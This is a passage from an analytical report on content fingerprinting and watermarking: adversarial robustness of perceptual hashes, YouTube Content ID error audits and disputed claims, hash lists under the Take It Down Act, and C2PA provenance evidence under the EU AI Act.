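DualShield resisted much larger changes in practice, although without a guarantee. Sun and colleagues attacked 300 pictures per hash, drawn equally from ImageNet, COCO and images generated by Stable Diffusion. The figures are averages over the eight hashes and three sizes of alteration:

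| Protection | Missed matches, full knowledge | Missed matches, answers only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Noisy comparisons | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Noisy comparisons and changes before publication | 11.8% | 1.3% |

With both protections, a tester with full knowledge succeeded in 0.1% of cases at the smallest size and 31% at the largest.

DualShield makes ordinary copies harder to find with some fingerprints. SSCD missed 2% of lightly cropped copies without DualShield and 79% with it, and its miss rate for slightly rotated copies rose from 1% to 69%. Most platforms would see far more crops than expert attacks, so for them the harm would outweigh the benefit. With several hashes, the changes made to images before publication also visibly altered their texture, which a photographer might not accept. Each certified decision takes about 5,100 comparisons of noisy pictures, so DualShield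 could only check a shortlist, and the ordinary search would first have to find the altered copy.

DualShield barely changed the measured false-match rates, which stayed at or near zero for six of the eight hashes. But the sample of 2,000 unrelated pairs was too small to rule out a rate as high as 0.18% per comparison, which is far more than a large registry can tolerate. NeuralHash had no false matches in this sample, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found different faces with identical NeuralHash values in a much larger collection. Sun and colleagues did not test whether DualShield prevents forged matches.

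### From laboratory tests to working platforms

None of these guarantees covers a picture that an AI model has redrawn. CertPHash's largest bound allows each colour value to change by up to eight steps, but brightening a picture by 5% moves a value of 200 by ten. A regenerated copy can also shift an edge by a pixel, which may change the values there by more than 100 steps. The system might still match such a copy, since light regeneration keeps the layout, but no certificate guarantees a match. The tests of RD-PHash and DualShield included AI-generated pictures as originals, but not AI-made versions of registered pictures, so they do not show whether either defence helps to find such versions.

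In the strongest attacks, the tester often knows more about the system than an outsider would. Keeping the model secret helps if the outsider then has to work with a different one, as the ISC21 winner's 10% miss rate suggests. But secrecy is hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues note that PDQ is open source and that third parties have extracted and published NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. Once a model is public, limiting uploads does little, because attackers can test alterations on their own computers.

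A platform might gain more from using two different kinds of fingerprint, since alterations aimed at learned models did not work against PDQ. If it accepted a match from either one, it would probably miss fewer copies but would get the false matches of both. If it required both to match, false matches would be harder to forge, but it would miss more copies. The benchmark did not test either rule against a tester who knew both fingerprints.

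Human review works well against forged matches, because the altered picture usually looks nothing like the registered one. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise treating a match as a possible source that a person must confirm. Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could overload a system with forged matches, and checking these would take up reviewers' time. Review doesn't catch missed matches, because reviewers normally see only the uploads the system has flagged.

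## Wrong claims and missed copies on working platforms

A wrong copyright claim can arise in several ways. In a match error, the software links an upload to the wrong work. In a registry error, the match is right but the registry lists a false owner or an expired right. A person or an automated tool can also file a claim without a match from the platform's software. Most public evidence concerns YouTube. The company publishes counts of its claims, and researchers have tested its Content ID system with thousands of uploads.

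### How a Content ID claim works

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over its users' uploads. Copyright owners supply reference recordings, and the software compares every new video with them. To register references directly, an owner must hold exclusive rights to a large body of original material that people often upload, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports, from YouTube's official figures, that only 7,626 rights holders had access that year and 4,454 of them used it. An independent musician usually has to go through a distributor, a company that delivers music to online services and can file claims for its clients.

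Each registry entry combines a reference recording with information from the owner, such as who owns which rights and in which countries. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) note in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* that YouTube does not require the date on which a copyright expires. YouTube's *Best practices for references* explains that the reference does not have to be a public video. Musicians therefore have no easy way to find out whether somebody else has registered their recording.

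According to a Google patent that Arnórsson and colleagues describe, the software first looks for the same recording, a step called Audio ID. If it finds no match, it compares melodies (Melody ID), which can identify a cover. One upload can receive several claims, for instance from a record label for the recording and from a music publisher for the composition.

The owner decides in advance whether a match should block the video, track its audience or run advertisements on it. Owners choose advertisements for more than 90% of claims, and by December 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion. The uploader sometimes receives a share, and a distributor may also keep part of the money. TuneCore, for example, passes on 80%, according to its *How does YouTube Content ID and Rights Ownership work?*.

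Owners can also act against videos that Content ID has not matched:

| Route | Who can use it | Content ID match needed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claim | Approved owners and distributors | Yes | The video stays up and the claimant receives advertising money |
| Manual claim | Approved owners who show a need for it | No | A claim on the video |
| Removal request | Any copyright owner | No | YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a strike |

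YouTube requires manual claimants to mark exactly which part of a video they are claiming, according to *Learn about Content ID claims*. A strike is a formal penalty, and a channel with several can lose its account.

When an uploader disputes a Content ID claim, the claimant reviews the dispute rather than a neutral judge. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it, request removal of the video or let the claim expire. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to respond. To reject the appeal, the claimant must file a removal request. The uploader can then file a counter-notification, a legal statement that the removal was a mistake, and the claimant has ten business days to show that it has sued. The whole process can take up to about seven weeks. YouTube holds the advertising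 money during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins.

### Why the dispute rate is not an error rate

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. They made up over 99% of all copyright actions on the site. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Those who lost and appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the claimant could pursue them only by suing, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

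The share of claims that were wrong may be higher than 0.51%, or than the 0.35% obtained by multiplying that figure by 67%, because uploaders dispute a wrong claim only if they notice it, realise it is wrong and think a dispute is worth the trouble. Most claims leave the video online, so an uploader who loses a few cents of advertising money has little reason to object. Disputing also carries a risk, since the claimant can respond with a removal request that puts a strike on the channel.

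Dispute outcomes are no better as a measure. Arnórsson and colleagues explain that the uploader typically wins because the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond within 30 days. They cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which claimants released eight and let the other 21 expire. A claimant who doesn't respond may know the claim was wrong, or may have decided that a video with few views was not worth the work.

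Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of the difference probably comes from a higher error rate, because YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of web-form requests to be likely false assertions of ownership. But uploaders also have a much stronger reason to object to a removal, which takes down the whole video, than to a claim on its advertising money.

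### An audit with known recordings

Researchers who want to measure errors directly have to upload works whose legal status they know and see which ones receive claims. Arnórsson and colleagues did this for a draft paper presented at the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in July 2026. They prepared 15,740 private videos with music and a blank screen. Nobody else could watch the videos, so the claims came from the software and not from copyright owners browsing the site.

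One sample contained 4,000 copyrighted 30-second excerpts from commercial recordings on Spotify. Another contained 790 recordings of classical pieces written before 1922. These compositions were out of copyright, and the recordings carried open licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID, so every claim on them was an error.

| Sample | Videos that received a claim | Claims that named the right work |
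|---|---|---|
| Commercial recordings | 2,186 of 4,000 (54.7%) | 97.9% |
| Free classical recordings | 359 of 790 (45.4%) | 92.6% |

The software was therefore good at recognising music. Of the claims on commercial recordings, 45 named the wrong work, and some of these may be labelling mistakes, because the researchers could read a claim's title but not hear the reference recording. Still, if 2% of all Content ID claims named the wrong work, there would have been about 50 million such claims in 2025, four times the number of disputes. Millions of errors could therefore exist without appearing in the dispute figures, although the 50 million is not an estimate of the real number, because the sample is not representative of YouTube's uploads.

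### Who benefits from Content ID

Almost half of the commercial recordings received no claim at all. The researchers asked how much of this the fingerprint could explain. A 2007 study by Google engineers had tested a similar algorithm, which recognised between 90% and 99.7% of registered recordings, depending on their length and sound quality. Arnórsson and colleagues corrected for such failures as follows:

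enforcement rate = (share of videos claimed × share of claims naming the right work) ÷ share the fingerprint can recognise

This gives about 59.5% (0.547 × 0.979 ÷ 0.90) with the lowest recognition rate and 53.7% with the highest. Even if the fingerprint missed one registered recording in ten, about 40% of the recordings it could recognise would still have received no correct claim, likely because their owners had not registered them or had chosen not to claim.

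The three major record labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, benefit most. About 90% of major-label recordings of average popularity received a claim, compared with 58% of those from other labels. The gap was widest for obscure recordings. From the least to the most popular tracks, the chance of a claim rose by 67 percentage points for independent labels but only by about 25 for the majors, which seem to register nearly everything.

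The majors were also named in 36% of the claims, although their own tracks made up only about 8% of the sample. This may be partly because smaller labels use the majors' distribution services. Some small labels may choose not to take part because they expect the income would not cover a distributor's fees, so the figures do not prove that YouTube shuts them out. Either way, an independent musician is less likely to collect money from copies of their work, however good the fingerprint is.

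### Match errors and registry errors in the audit

The 790 free classical recordings received 417 claims. In 295 of them, Content ID reported a match with a registered recording that was not the one in the video. For example, it could identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's 2010 recording. These look like match errors, which are understandable when musicians play from the same score.

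The other 122 were claims on the composition. The software usually recognised the piece correctly, but nobody owned it any more, so the error was in the registry. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims, twice as many as any other claimant. Some of its entries named the wrong composer. One listed a piece by Joseph Haydn, who lived in the 18th century, as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with false assertions of copyright, though they cannot tell whether it was deliberate or careless.

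The split between 295 and 122 is less certain than it looks, because a wrong match and a wrong registry entry produce the same claim. If somebody had registered the free recording from the 1960s under another artist's name, Content ID would have matched it correctly and the registry would have been wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires listening to the reference recording, which YouTube could do but outside researchers could not.

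A third sample, of 630 compositions from the late 19th and the 20th century, isolated the registry's effect more cleanly. All were still under copyright in the European Union, but only some were in the United States. For instance, Shostakovich's first symphony is free to use in the United States, but his fifth is not. Content ID can limit a claim to particular countries, so claims on the free works should not have applied in the United States. Yet 49% of them did, compared with 62% of claims on works still protected there.

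When the researchers compared works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between six and nine percentage points. Owners apparently set the countries for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each piece. The software had recognised the music, so a more accurate fingerprint would not change these results.

The team uploaded the recordings between October 2023 and April 2025 without altering them to evade Content ID. The three samples were not designed to test AI-made versions, and the paper does not report how often Content ID detects such versions.

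### Murphy Campbell and the recordings she had not registered

News reports can show that an error happened, and sometimes why, but not how often such errors happen, because journalists mostly hear from musicians who noticed a wrong claim and complained publicly. Even a good report can omit the reference file or the match record, which leaves the cause uncertain.

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina who performs traditional ballads, had two problems in 2026. In January she found songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the vocals sounded odd. She concluded that someone had taken her performances from YouTube, made AI covers of them and released the covers under her name. O’Brien (2026) ran one of the songs through two AI detectors for *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, and the results seemed to support Campbell's suspicion.

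On 25 March, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" claimed several of Campbell's YouTube videos through Content ID, using videos they had uploaded through the distributor Vydia, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). The uploaded videos were never public. YouTube told Campbell that she was now sharing the revenue from her video of "Darling Corey" with the owners of the music in it. The songs she performs are too old for anyone to own, but she has rights in her own recordings. By early April, Vydia had released the claims and banned the user.

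OECD's *AI-Generated Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the claims to an AI copy of Campbell's music in a summary that is AI-generated. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, denied this, saying that the AI covers had nothing to do with Vydia and that people had probably noticed Campbell's recordings were missing from the databases that distributors use, and registered them first.

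LaManna's explanation is plausible, because the easiest way to claim a recording is to register the recording itself. His supporting argument, that an AI version could not cause a claim because Content ID requires an exact match, is weaker. Content ID can also match melodies, and in the NBER audit it repeatedly linked a classical performance to what appeared to be a different recording of the same piece, so a close AI imitation might match its source. Vydia had an interest in playing down the affair, and nobody has published the reference files that would settle the question.

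The registry listed the wrong owner, whichever recording was in those files. If the files contained Campbell's own performances, the attribution was reversed and no AI was involved. If they contained AI covers, the fingerprint linked two different recordings, although one was derived from the other.

YouTube acknowledged in its transparency report for the first half of 2021 that reference files can contain flawed or conflicting ownership data, and said that Content ID is designed to handle such conflicts among its partners. That safeguard does not help in a case like Campbell's, because the rightful owner has no entry in the registry for the false entry to conflict with.

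LaManna also said 0.02% of the more than 6 million claims Vydia had filed were found to be invalid. That would be about 1,200 claims. Like the dispute rate, this figure probably leaves out most wrong claims that nobody challenged.

Giving more musicians direct access to Content ID would let people like Campbell register first, but it would also let more people make false entries. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest that YouTube let small owners search for copies of their work and receive reports, but demand stronger proof of ownership before letting anyone take money or block a video.

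### Samantha Shokin and a claim with no known match

Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic and posted it on YouTube, where it got about 125,000 views. She later discovered that DJs were using her voice in dozens of songs. They had bought it in a sample pack from Loopmasters, which apologised and arranged royalties (TechSpot, *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording*, 2026, citing an investigation by the news site 404 Media).

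In October 2026 YouTube removed Shokin's video after a complaint from Media Nov Records. The company describes itself as a music distributor and told 404 Media it runs 500 YouTube channels. The channels reporters examined held repetitive electronic music with AI-generated pictures. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that Media Nov's website dates its founding to 1996, but that the Irish company register shows it was incorporated on 10 October 2025, years after Shokin made her recording.

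Shokin sent two counter-notifications, and YouTube rejected both. The second time, it wrote that it was "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason" for filing one and told her to contact the copyright holder. The ten-day period in which a claimant must sue starts only if YouTube accepts a counter-notification, so Media Nov never had to defend its claim in court. Media Nov also didn't answer messages from Shokin and Loopmasters, which it later blamed on its spam folder.

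After 404 Media contacted Media Nov, the company asked Shokin for proof of ownership, then withdrew its request within minutes. It explained that the video had no views or revenue, although the view count was public. YouTube restored the video about a day later. 404 Media published its report on 16 November. Media Nov still maintains that it holds rights in "the relevant musical content" and mentioned the composer Philip Koutev, who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. An arrangement can have its own copyright, but that would not make Media Nov the owner of Shokin's recording.

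The complaint was a removal request, not a Content ID claim, so the case is not evidence of a Content ID error. It is unknown whether any fingerprint played a part. Media Nov advertises automated takedowns and "AI-powered content recognition", and Novaknown states that such a tool filed the complaint, but nobody has published a record of a match. Media Nov did not answer when 404 Media asked which work in its catalogue prompted the complaint.

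The sample pack is one possible explanation, since shared samples can cause this kind of error. A client of Media Nov may have released a track containing Shokin's voice, and an automated tool may then have reported her original as the copy. A careless or dishonest employee could equally have filed the request by hand. In either case, YouTube acted on an ownership claim it had apparently not checked, and its appeal process twice failed to correct the mistake.

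### Copies that people found before the software did

The AI covers on Campbell's Spotify profile were missed copies, since she found them herself. LaManna said that Campbell's recordings were still absent from the recognition databases in April, so the software probably had nothing to compare the covers with, and the case does not show that a fingerprint failed. The same gap let one person release imitations of her music and another claim her originals.

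An uncredited AI edit of a song by the band Stick Figure spread through a network of music accounts. According to *Stick Figure fought AI bootleggers over its song. Is this streaming's future?* (2026), the band's managers first had to convince distributors and streaming services that the track was fraud, not a cover or remix. One manager, Thomas Cussins, said its maker had altered the original audio to get past an AI company's safeguards. If he is right, a filter failed, but his claim comes from one side of the dispute.

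Even a correct match might not have resolved the matter quickly. Streaming services carry many legitimate covers and remixes, so after a system matches a new track to its source, someone still has to decide whether the new track's maker had permission. Meanwhile, the edit was gaining listeners, and the managers were worried about lost revenue and the band's reputation.

Many imitations are not copies of any particular work, so a search for registered songs would not find them. In April 2023, a new song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd drew millions of views in a few days before streaming services removed it. Allyn (2025) reported on AI songs that imitate real artists for the US broadcaster NPR. He quoted a Los Angeles musician who was angrier about the identity theft than about the fraction of a cent his band lost on each play.

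In August 2026, YouTube began listing complaints about AI likenesses beside Content ID claims (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). Such a complaint can block a video but does not put a strike on the channel, and the person imitated cannot choose a share of the advertising money instead.

Sony Music has asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 deepfakes of its artists' music, according to Music Business Worldwide. A great many imitations therefore reached the services. The rate of missed matches can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how many others the services blocked at upload, how many remain online, or how many of the 135,000 copied a registered recording.

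### Hash lists and the Take It Down Act

Platforms that search for child sexual abuse images use a different kind of registry, called a hash list, which contains fingerprints of images that trained analysts have confirmed as illegal. Organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States supply these lists to platforms.

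A hash list can match an upload only to images already on it. A newly generated image is absent until somebody reports or discovers it, an analyst confirms that it is illegal, and the organisation adds its fingerprint. Lists are therefore most useful when the same images circulate for years, and they cover a shrinking share of the material if more of it is new. A platform cannot assume that an upload is lawful because it has no match. It also needs user reports, trained reviewers, and software that can flag unfamiliar material for them. The makers of image generators have to prevent their tools from producing such images.

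US law takes a similar approach to intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers both real images and AI-made fakes of identifiable people. It gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal request process. After a valid request from the person shown, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

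The Act does not define "identical", so the duty could cover only the same file or also the same picture in another size or format. Neither reading covers a new fake of the same person, so that person would have to find it and send another request. The Act also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and does not require an appeal procedure. Someone whose lawful picture is removed after a false request may therefore have even fewer ways to get it back than Shokin had.

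## Fingerprints and watermarks as provenance evidence for AI oversight

Copyright owners use matching to find copies of their works. Regulators, journalists and courts may want to use it to find out whether an AI system made a picture, and which company provided the system. The best evidence is a manifest, a signed record attached to the file under the C2PA standard, but a picture can lose its manifest when somebody uploads it. Watermarks and fingerprints can help an investigator find the manifest again, but they may lead to the wrong one.

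### One image from signing to recovery

Suppose an AI system generates a picture of a flooded street, and somebody posts it on a social network.

1. The provider's software hides a watermark in the pixels. The watermark carries a key, a number that points to the picture's record.
2. The software computes a fingerprint of the watermarked picture.
3. It writes a manifest that names the AI system and includes the key, the fingerprint and a cryptographic hash of the file. It signs the manifest, attaches it to the picture and stores a copy in an online repository.
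4. The social network shrinks and recompresses the picture and drops the manifest. The hash would no longer fit the file anyway.
5. A fact-checker's software reads the watermark or recomputes the fingerprint and sends it to the repository, which returns one or more candidate manifests.

A copy can end up with no manifest if the provider never marked the picture, if the repository has no record of it, or if cropping destroys the watermark and changes the fingerprint too much to match. The last step can return the wrong manifest if a photograph of a different flooded street has a similar fingerprint or if somebody has copied the watermark onto another picture.

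C2PA version 2.4, published in April 2026, lets software use a soft binding (a fingerprint or watermark) to look up a manifest, but not to replace the cryptographic hash, which the standard calls a hard binding. The signature on a recovered manifest still shows who issued it, but no hash ties the manifest to the copy being checked. If somebody added a drowning man to a photo of a flooded street before reposting it, the recovered manifest would be genuine but would describe the photo without him.

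In September 2026 the official list of soft-binding methods had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. The ISCC code was the only listed fingerprint that is an open standard for several media, so an outside investigator often depends on a company's own service. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that version 2.4 says software "should" use a listed method, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer documentation page, *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms*, describes this as a requirement.

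### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't name a technique or set a maximum error rate.

The duty now applies to both new and older systems. It took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave older systems until 2 December 2026.

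The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out how providers can do this. Its final text, published in June, treats the available techniques differently:

| Technique | Status under the code |
|---|---|
| Signed metadata, such as a C2PA manifest | Required if the file format can carry it |
| Invisible watermark | Required, except for very short text |
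| Fingerprinting or logging of outputs | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
| Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content | Optional, and not yet reliable enough to meet the law's requirements |

Providers generally need both metadata and a watermark for pictures, sound and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. A provider may use other techniques if it can prove to regulators that they work at least as well.

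Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers.

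Signatories must also offer a free tool that checks for their marks. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each provider's tool in turn. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their tools work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the picture that indicates which tool to use.

Under the code, providers must measure error rates on their own output and on other content. They must test their marks against ordinary changes, such as cropping and screenshots, and against deliberate copying, removal and regeneration. But the code sets no passing threshold and includes no tests on lookalikes. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company can use its own, so two companies may get equally low error rates on tests of very different difficulty.

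A regulator checking whether a provider complies has an easier task than an investigator tracing a picture found online. The regulator can generate new pictures with the provider's system and see whether they carry the marks. An unmarked picture from a social network is much weaker evidence of a breach, because somebody may have removed the marks.

### How much a second signal adds

In the October 2026 soft-binding benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked the registered works, applied the same ordinary edits as in the fingerprint tests, and recorded which signals still worked. The image watermark was TrustMark, which has an openly licensed version.

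| Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark worked | Fingerprint worked | Both worked | At least one worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: TrustMark and DINOv2-S | 62% | 61% | 55% | 69% |
| Images: TrustMark and ISC21 winner | 62% | 76% | 60% | 78% |
| Audio: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 21% | 71% |
| Video: Video Seal and ISCC Video-Code | 92% | 62% | 62% | 92% |

At least one of the two image signals in the first row worked for 69% of copies. If they had failed independently, the figure would have been 85%, but both failed on the hardest edits, such as large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, and screenshots that placed the picture inside a larger frame. The watermark did better with noise and added text, and the fingerprint did better with added borders and slight rotation.

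The last column overstates what a working service would achieve because it counts a copy as found if either signal was right. A real service has to decide which signal to trust when they disagree. The results apply only to ordinary edits.

The watermark figures measure different abilities. TrustMark's 62% is the share of copies from which the software recovered the exact key, which it could use to look up a record. Video Seal's 92% is the share that passed a check against a key the software already knew. Passing that check is enough to confirm a suspected source but not always enough to find an unknown one.

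At the setting that the benchmark rated best, 98.8% of the bits in the image watermark PixelSeal survived ordinary JPEG compression. Every picture passed the check against its expected key, but only 32% had all 256 bits right, which an exact-match lookup would require. A registry could search for the closest key instead, but it would then need a threshold for what counts as a match, as a fingerprint search does.

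AudioSeal's keys have 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible keys. In a test with 200 tracks, two received the same key by chance. A registry with more than 65,536 tracks would have to reuse keys, so even a perfectly read watermark could match several recordings.

Adding a watermark can also stop a picture's fingerprint from matching the original's. Watermarking moved 62% of pictures past the match limit for ISCC, 5.7% for DINOv2-S and 0.3% for PDQ. The likely cause of the ISCC result is its border-trimming step, which also made the code easy to mislead with deliberate alterations. When the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals, ISCC's detection of edited copies fell from 47% to 19%. Providers can avoid this by computing the fingerprint after they add the watermark, as in the flooded-street example.

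### Watermarks detected in unmarked pictures

A watermark detector can find a message in an unwatermarked image. TrustMark's detector did so for 5.9% to 15.3% of 85 such images, depending on the version. An image counted as a false positive if the detector found a message in the original or in any of three ordinary edits of it.

Error correction can make watermark software find a message where none was written. Its purpose is to recover a message after some of the bits have changed. The simplest method writes every bit three times, so if 000 is damaged and becomes 010, the software still reads it as 000. But each of the eight possible three-bit patterns is within one change of either 000 or 111, so this decoder would find a message in any random bits. TrustMark's code is much stricter, but it still corrects some random patterns into valid messages.

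The solution is to check whether the message belongs to a real record. TrustMark's message has 61 bits, so a random message has about a four in a trillion chance of matching one of ten million registered keys. With a 16-bit key and 10,000 records, the chance would be 15%.

Suppose an investigator checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 are edited copies of one provider's output. In a larger test on unregistered product photographs, TrustMark's detector found a message in 2.7% of checks. DINOv2-S falsely matched 0.67% of unregistered pictures in a registry of about 99,000. At those rates, and with nobody trying to mislead the system, the investigator would get roughly these results:

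| What counts as a match | True matches | False matches | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds any watermark message | 6,200 | 26,800 | 19% |
| The message equals a registered key | 6,200 | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| The fingerprint passes its threshold | 6,100 | 6,600 | 48% |
| Key and fingerprint lead to the same record | 5,500 | Almost none | Almost 100% |

The same watermark could therefore be nearly useless or very reliable, depending on what the software does with the message. A public tool that reports only "watermark found" leaves out the information an investigator needs most.

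### What a published fingerprint reveals

Anyone who has a manifest can see the fingerprint stored in it, and that fingerprint can reveal something about the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a neural network on about 100,000 product photographs to reconstruct small thumbnails from fingerprints. The thumbnails made from embeddings showed recognisable colours, layouts and types of object.

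They then used each thumbnail to search for its original among 5,000 pictures. The search ranked the original first 1.7% of the time for DINOv2-S and 0.2% for PDQ, compared with 0.02% by chance. These rates are low, but a rough outline could still matter if the picture was private. The network had also trained on the same kind of product photograph, which gave it an advantage.

A provider can reduce the risk by converting the embedding into a short code with a secret key. A network trained with the wrong key did no better than chance. The protection lowered the detection rate from 61% to 52%, and anyone who obtained the key could again recover some information. The provider could also keep the fingerprints on its own server and publish only a reference number, but outsiders would then have to rely on the provider's search.

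### Watermarks after regeneration or copying

An AI model can remove a picture's watermark by redrawing the picture, without changing what it shows. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to an image and reconstructing it removes invisible watermarks in the pixels. Fingerprints may not help much either, since DINOv2 ranked the right original first for only 3% of AI-rebuilt pictures in the test by Wang and colleagues. The benchmark's 69% success rate for ordinary edits could therefore fall close to zero for AI-rebuilt pictures, though nobody has tested watermarks and fingerprints together on them.

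Some watermarks are harder to remove because the provider adds them before the picture exists. The provider can use a secret key to choose the sign of each value in a diffusion model's starting noise. The noise still looks random, so the picture looks normal. Software reads the mark by running the generation process backwards to estimate the original noise.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can transfer such a watermark to a different picture, so a harmful image could appear to come from a provider that never made it. *Dual-Guard* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a second mark that depends on the finished picture. If somebody copies the first mark onto new content, the second mark won't match, which exposes the copying. The second mark also shows where a picture has been partly edited, because it fails only in the edited area.

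In tests on 2,400 samples, the system rejected 0.3% of untouched pictures and wrongly reported tampering in 0.1%. It detected at least 99.9% of the transferred watermarks and edits. However, the attackers in the tests did not know the secret key or tailor their changes to both marks.

Dual-Guard also doesn't search a registry, so an investigator can use it only to check a picture against one record that somebody has already found. The provider has to keep about 64 kilobytes of reference data for each picture, which is affordable at 640 gigabytes for ten million pictures. The system cannot check pictures the provider generated before adopting it.

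### Registries of AI output

A provider could also store a fingerprint of everything its system generates, much as the text logs described earlier store what a language model writes. The provider could then still identify a copy after somebody removes the watermark, provided the copy still matches the stored fingerprint.

Singhi and colleagues designed their 96-bit DINOHash for such a registry. Each provider encrypts its fingerprints, signs them and adds them to a shared database. When somebody submits a picture, the database compares the encrypted fingerprints without revealing them, and several organisations must cooperate to decrypt the result. If no stored fingerprint is close enough, the system uses a classifier that looks for general signs of AI generation.

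The encryption protects users' pictures, but it also makes a match hard to check. Suppose the database matches a news photograph of a burning building to an AI-generated image. An investigator would want to see that image, but the database may hold only its encrypted fingerprint. Singhi and colleagues suggest that providers could also store encrypted copies of the pictures and jointly decrypt them in agreed cases, such as very close matches. Without that option, the photographer could not show that the two pictures are different.

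Sharma, Carvalho and Bhunia (2025), in *Provenance of AI-Generated Images*, propose a different kind of registry, with one collection of AI-generated images and another of human-made ones. A new image gets the label of whichever collection contains its nearest neighbour. They tested this with 9,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 6,074 human artworks, using four-fifths of each set as the registry and the rest as queries. CLIP, the best embedding they tested, gave the right label 99.5% of the time.

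The test was easier than real use. The AI images came from prompts such as "A neon concert hall in low poly style", while the human pictures came from an existing art collection, so the system could do well by recognising subjects and styles. The researchers did not test photographs of the scenes shown in the AI images.

The labelling rule also has no threshold, so it labels every picture, however unfamiliar. If a photograph of a lighthouse is at a distance of 0.30 from the nearest AI image and 0.31 from the nearest human-made picture, the system labels it AI-made. Adding more AI images of lighthouses to the registry can only make that mistake more likely. Sharma and colleagues also store hashes of the embeddings on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. This can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that its label was right or that a similar picture has the same origin.

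The larger an output registry is, the more lookalikes it contains. A provider that generated ten million images a day would have 3.65 billion entries after a year. By the Np calculation, it would need a pair-level false-match rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹² to keep false matches to 1% of queries, which is far below any rate the soft-binding benchmark could measure.

A real photograph can also match a registered AI image that was made from it. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest, somebody else uses an AI tool to brighten the sky, and the tool's provider registers the result as AI output. When a newspaper publishes the original photograph, the registry correctly matches it to the edited version but reverses the attribution by labeling the photograph as AI-made.

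The EU code may prevent some of these errors. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when a user feeds a picture into their system, so a signed photograph should keep its earlier history. The code also encourages them to record what the AI changed. Neither measure helps if the photograph lost its metadata before the edit.

### What an investigator can conclude

In the benchmark, the TrustMark watermark and the DINOv2-S fingerprint both worked for 55% of altered copies. Only the watermark worked for about 7%, only the fingerprint for about 6%, and neither for 31%. A picture from the registered source could therefore produce any of these results, but some are much stronger evidence of that source than others.

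When the watermark and fingerprint lead to the same record, the picture very probably comes from the one registered there. Coincidence is unlikely because a random key and an accidental resemblance would both have to point to the same record. An attacker could still produce this agreement by copying the watermark and forging the fingerprint match. The picture may also have been altered, so the investigator should compare it with the registered picture before relying on the manifest's description.

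A photograph of a real scene can correctly carry an AI mark, because Article 50(2) covers manipulated as well as generated content. The mark may be there because somebody used AI to remove a lamp post. An investigator who reports only that a picture "contains an AI watermark" could lead the public to dismiss a real event.

If only the watermark is present, the investigator should first check whether its key is in the registry. A valid key with no fingerprint match may mean that someone has covered the picture with text, added noise, or copied the watermark onto a different picture. Comparing the picture with the registered one will usually show whether the watermark was copied, because a copied watermark can appear on a picture that otherwise has nothing in common with the registered one.

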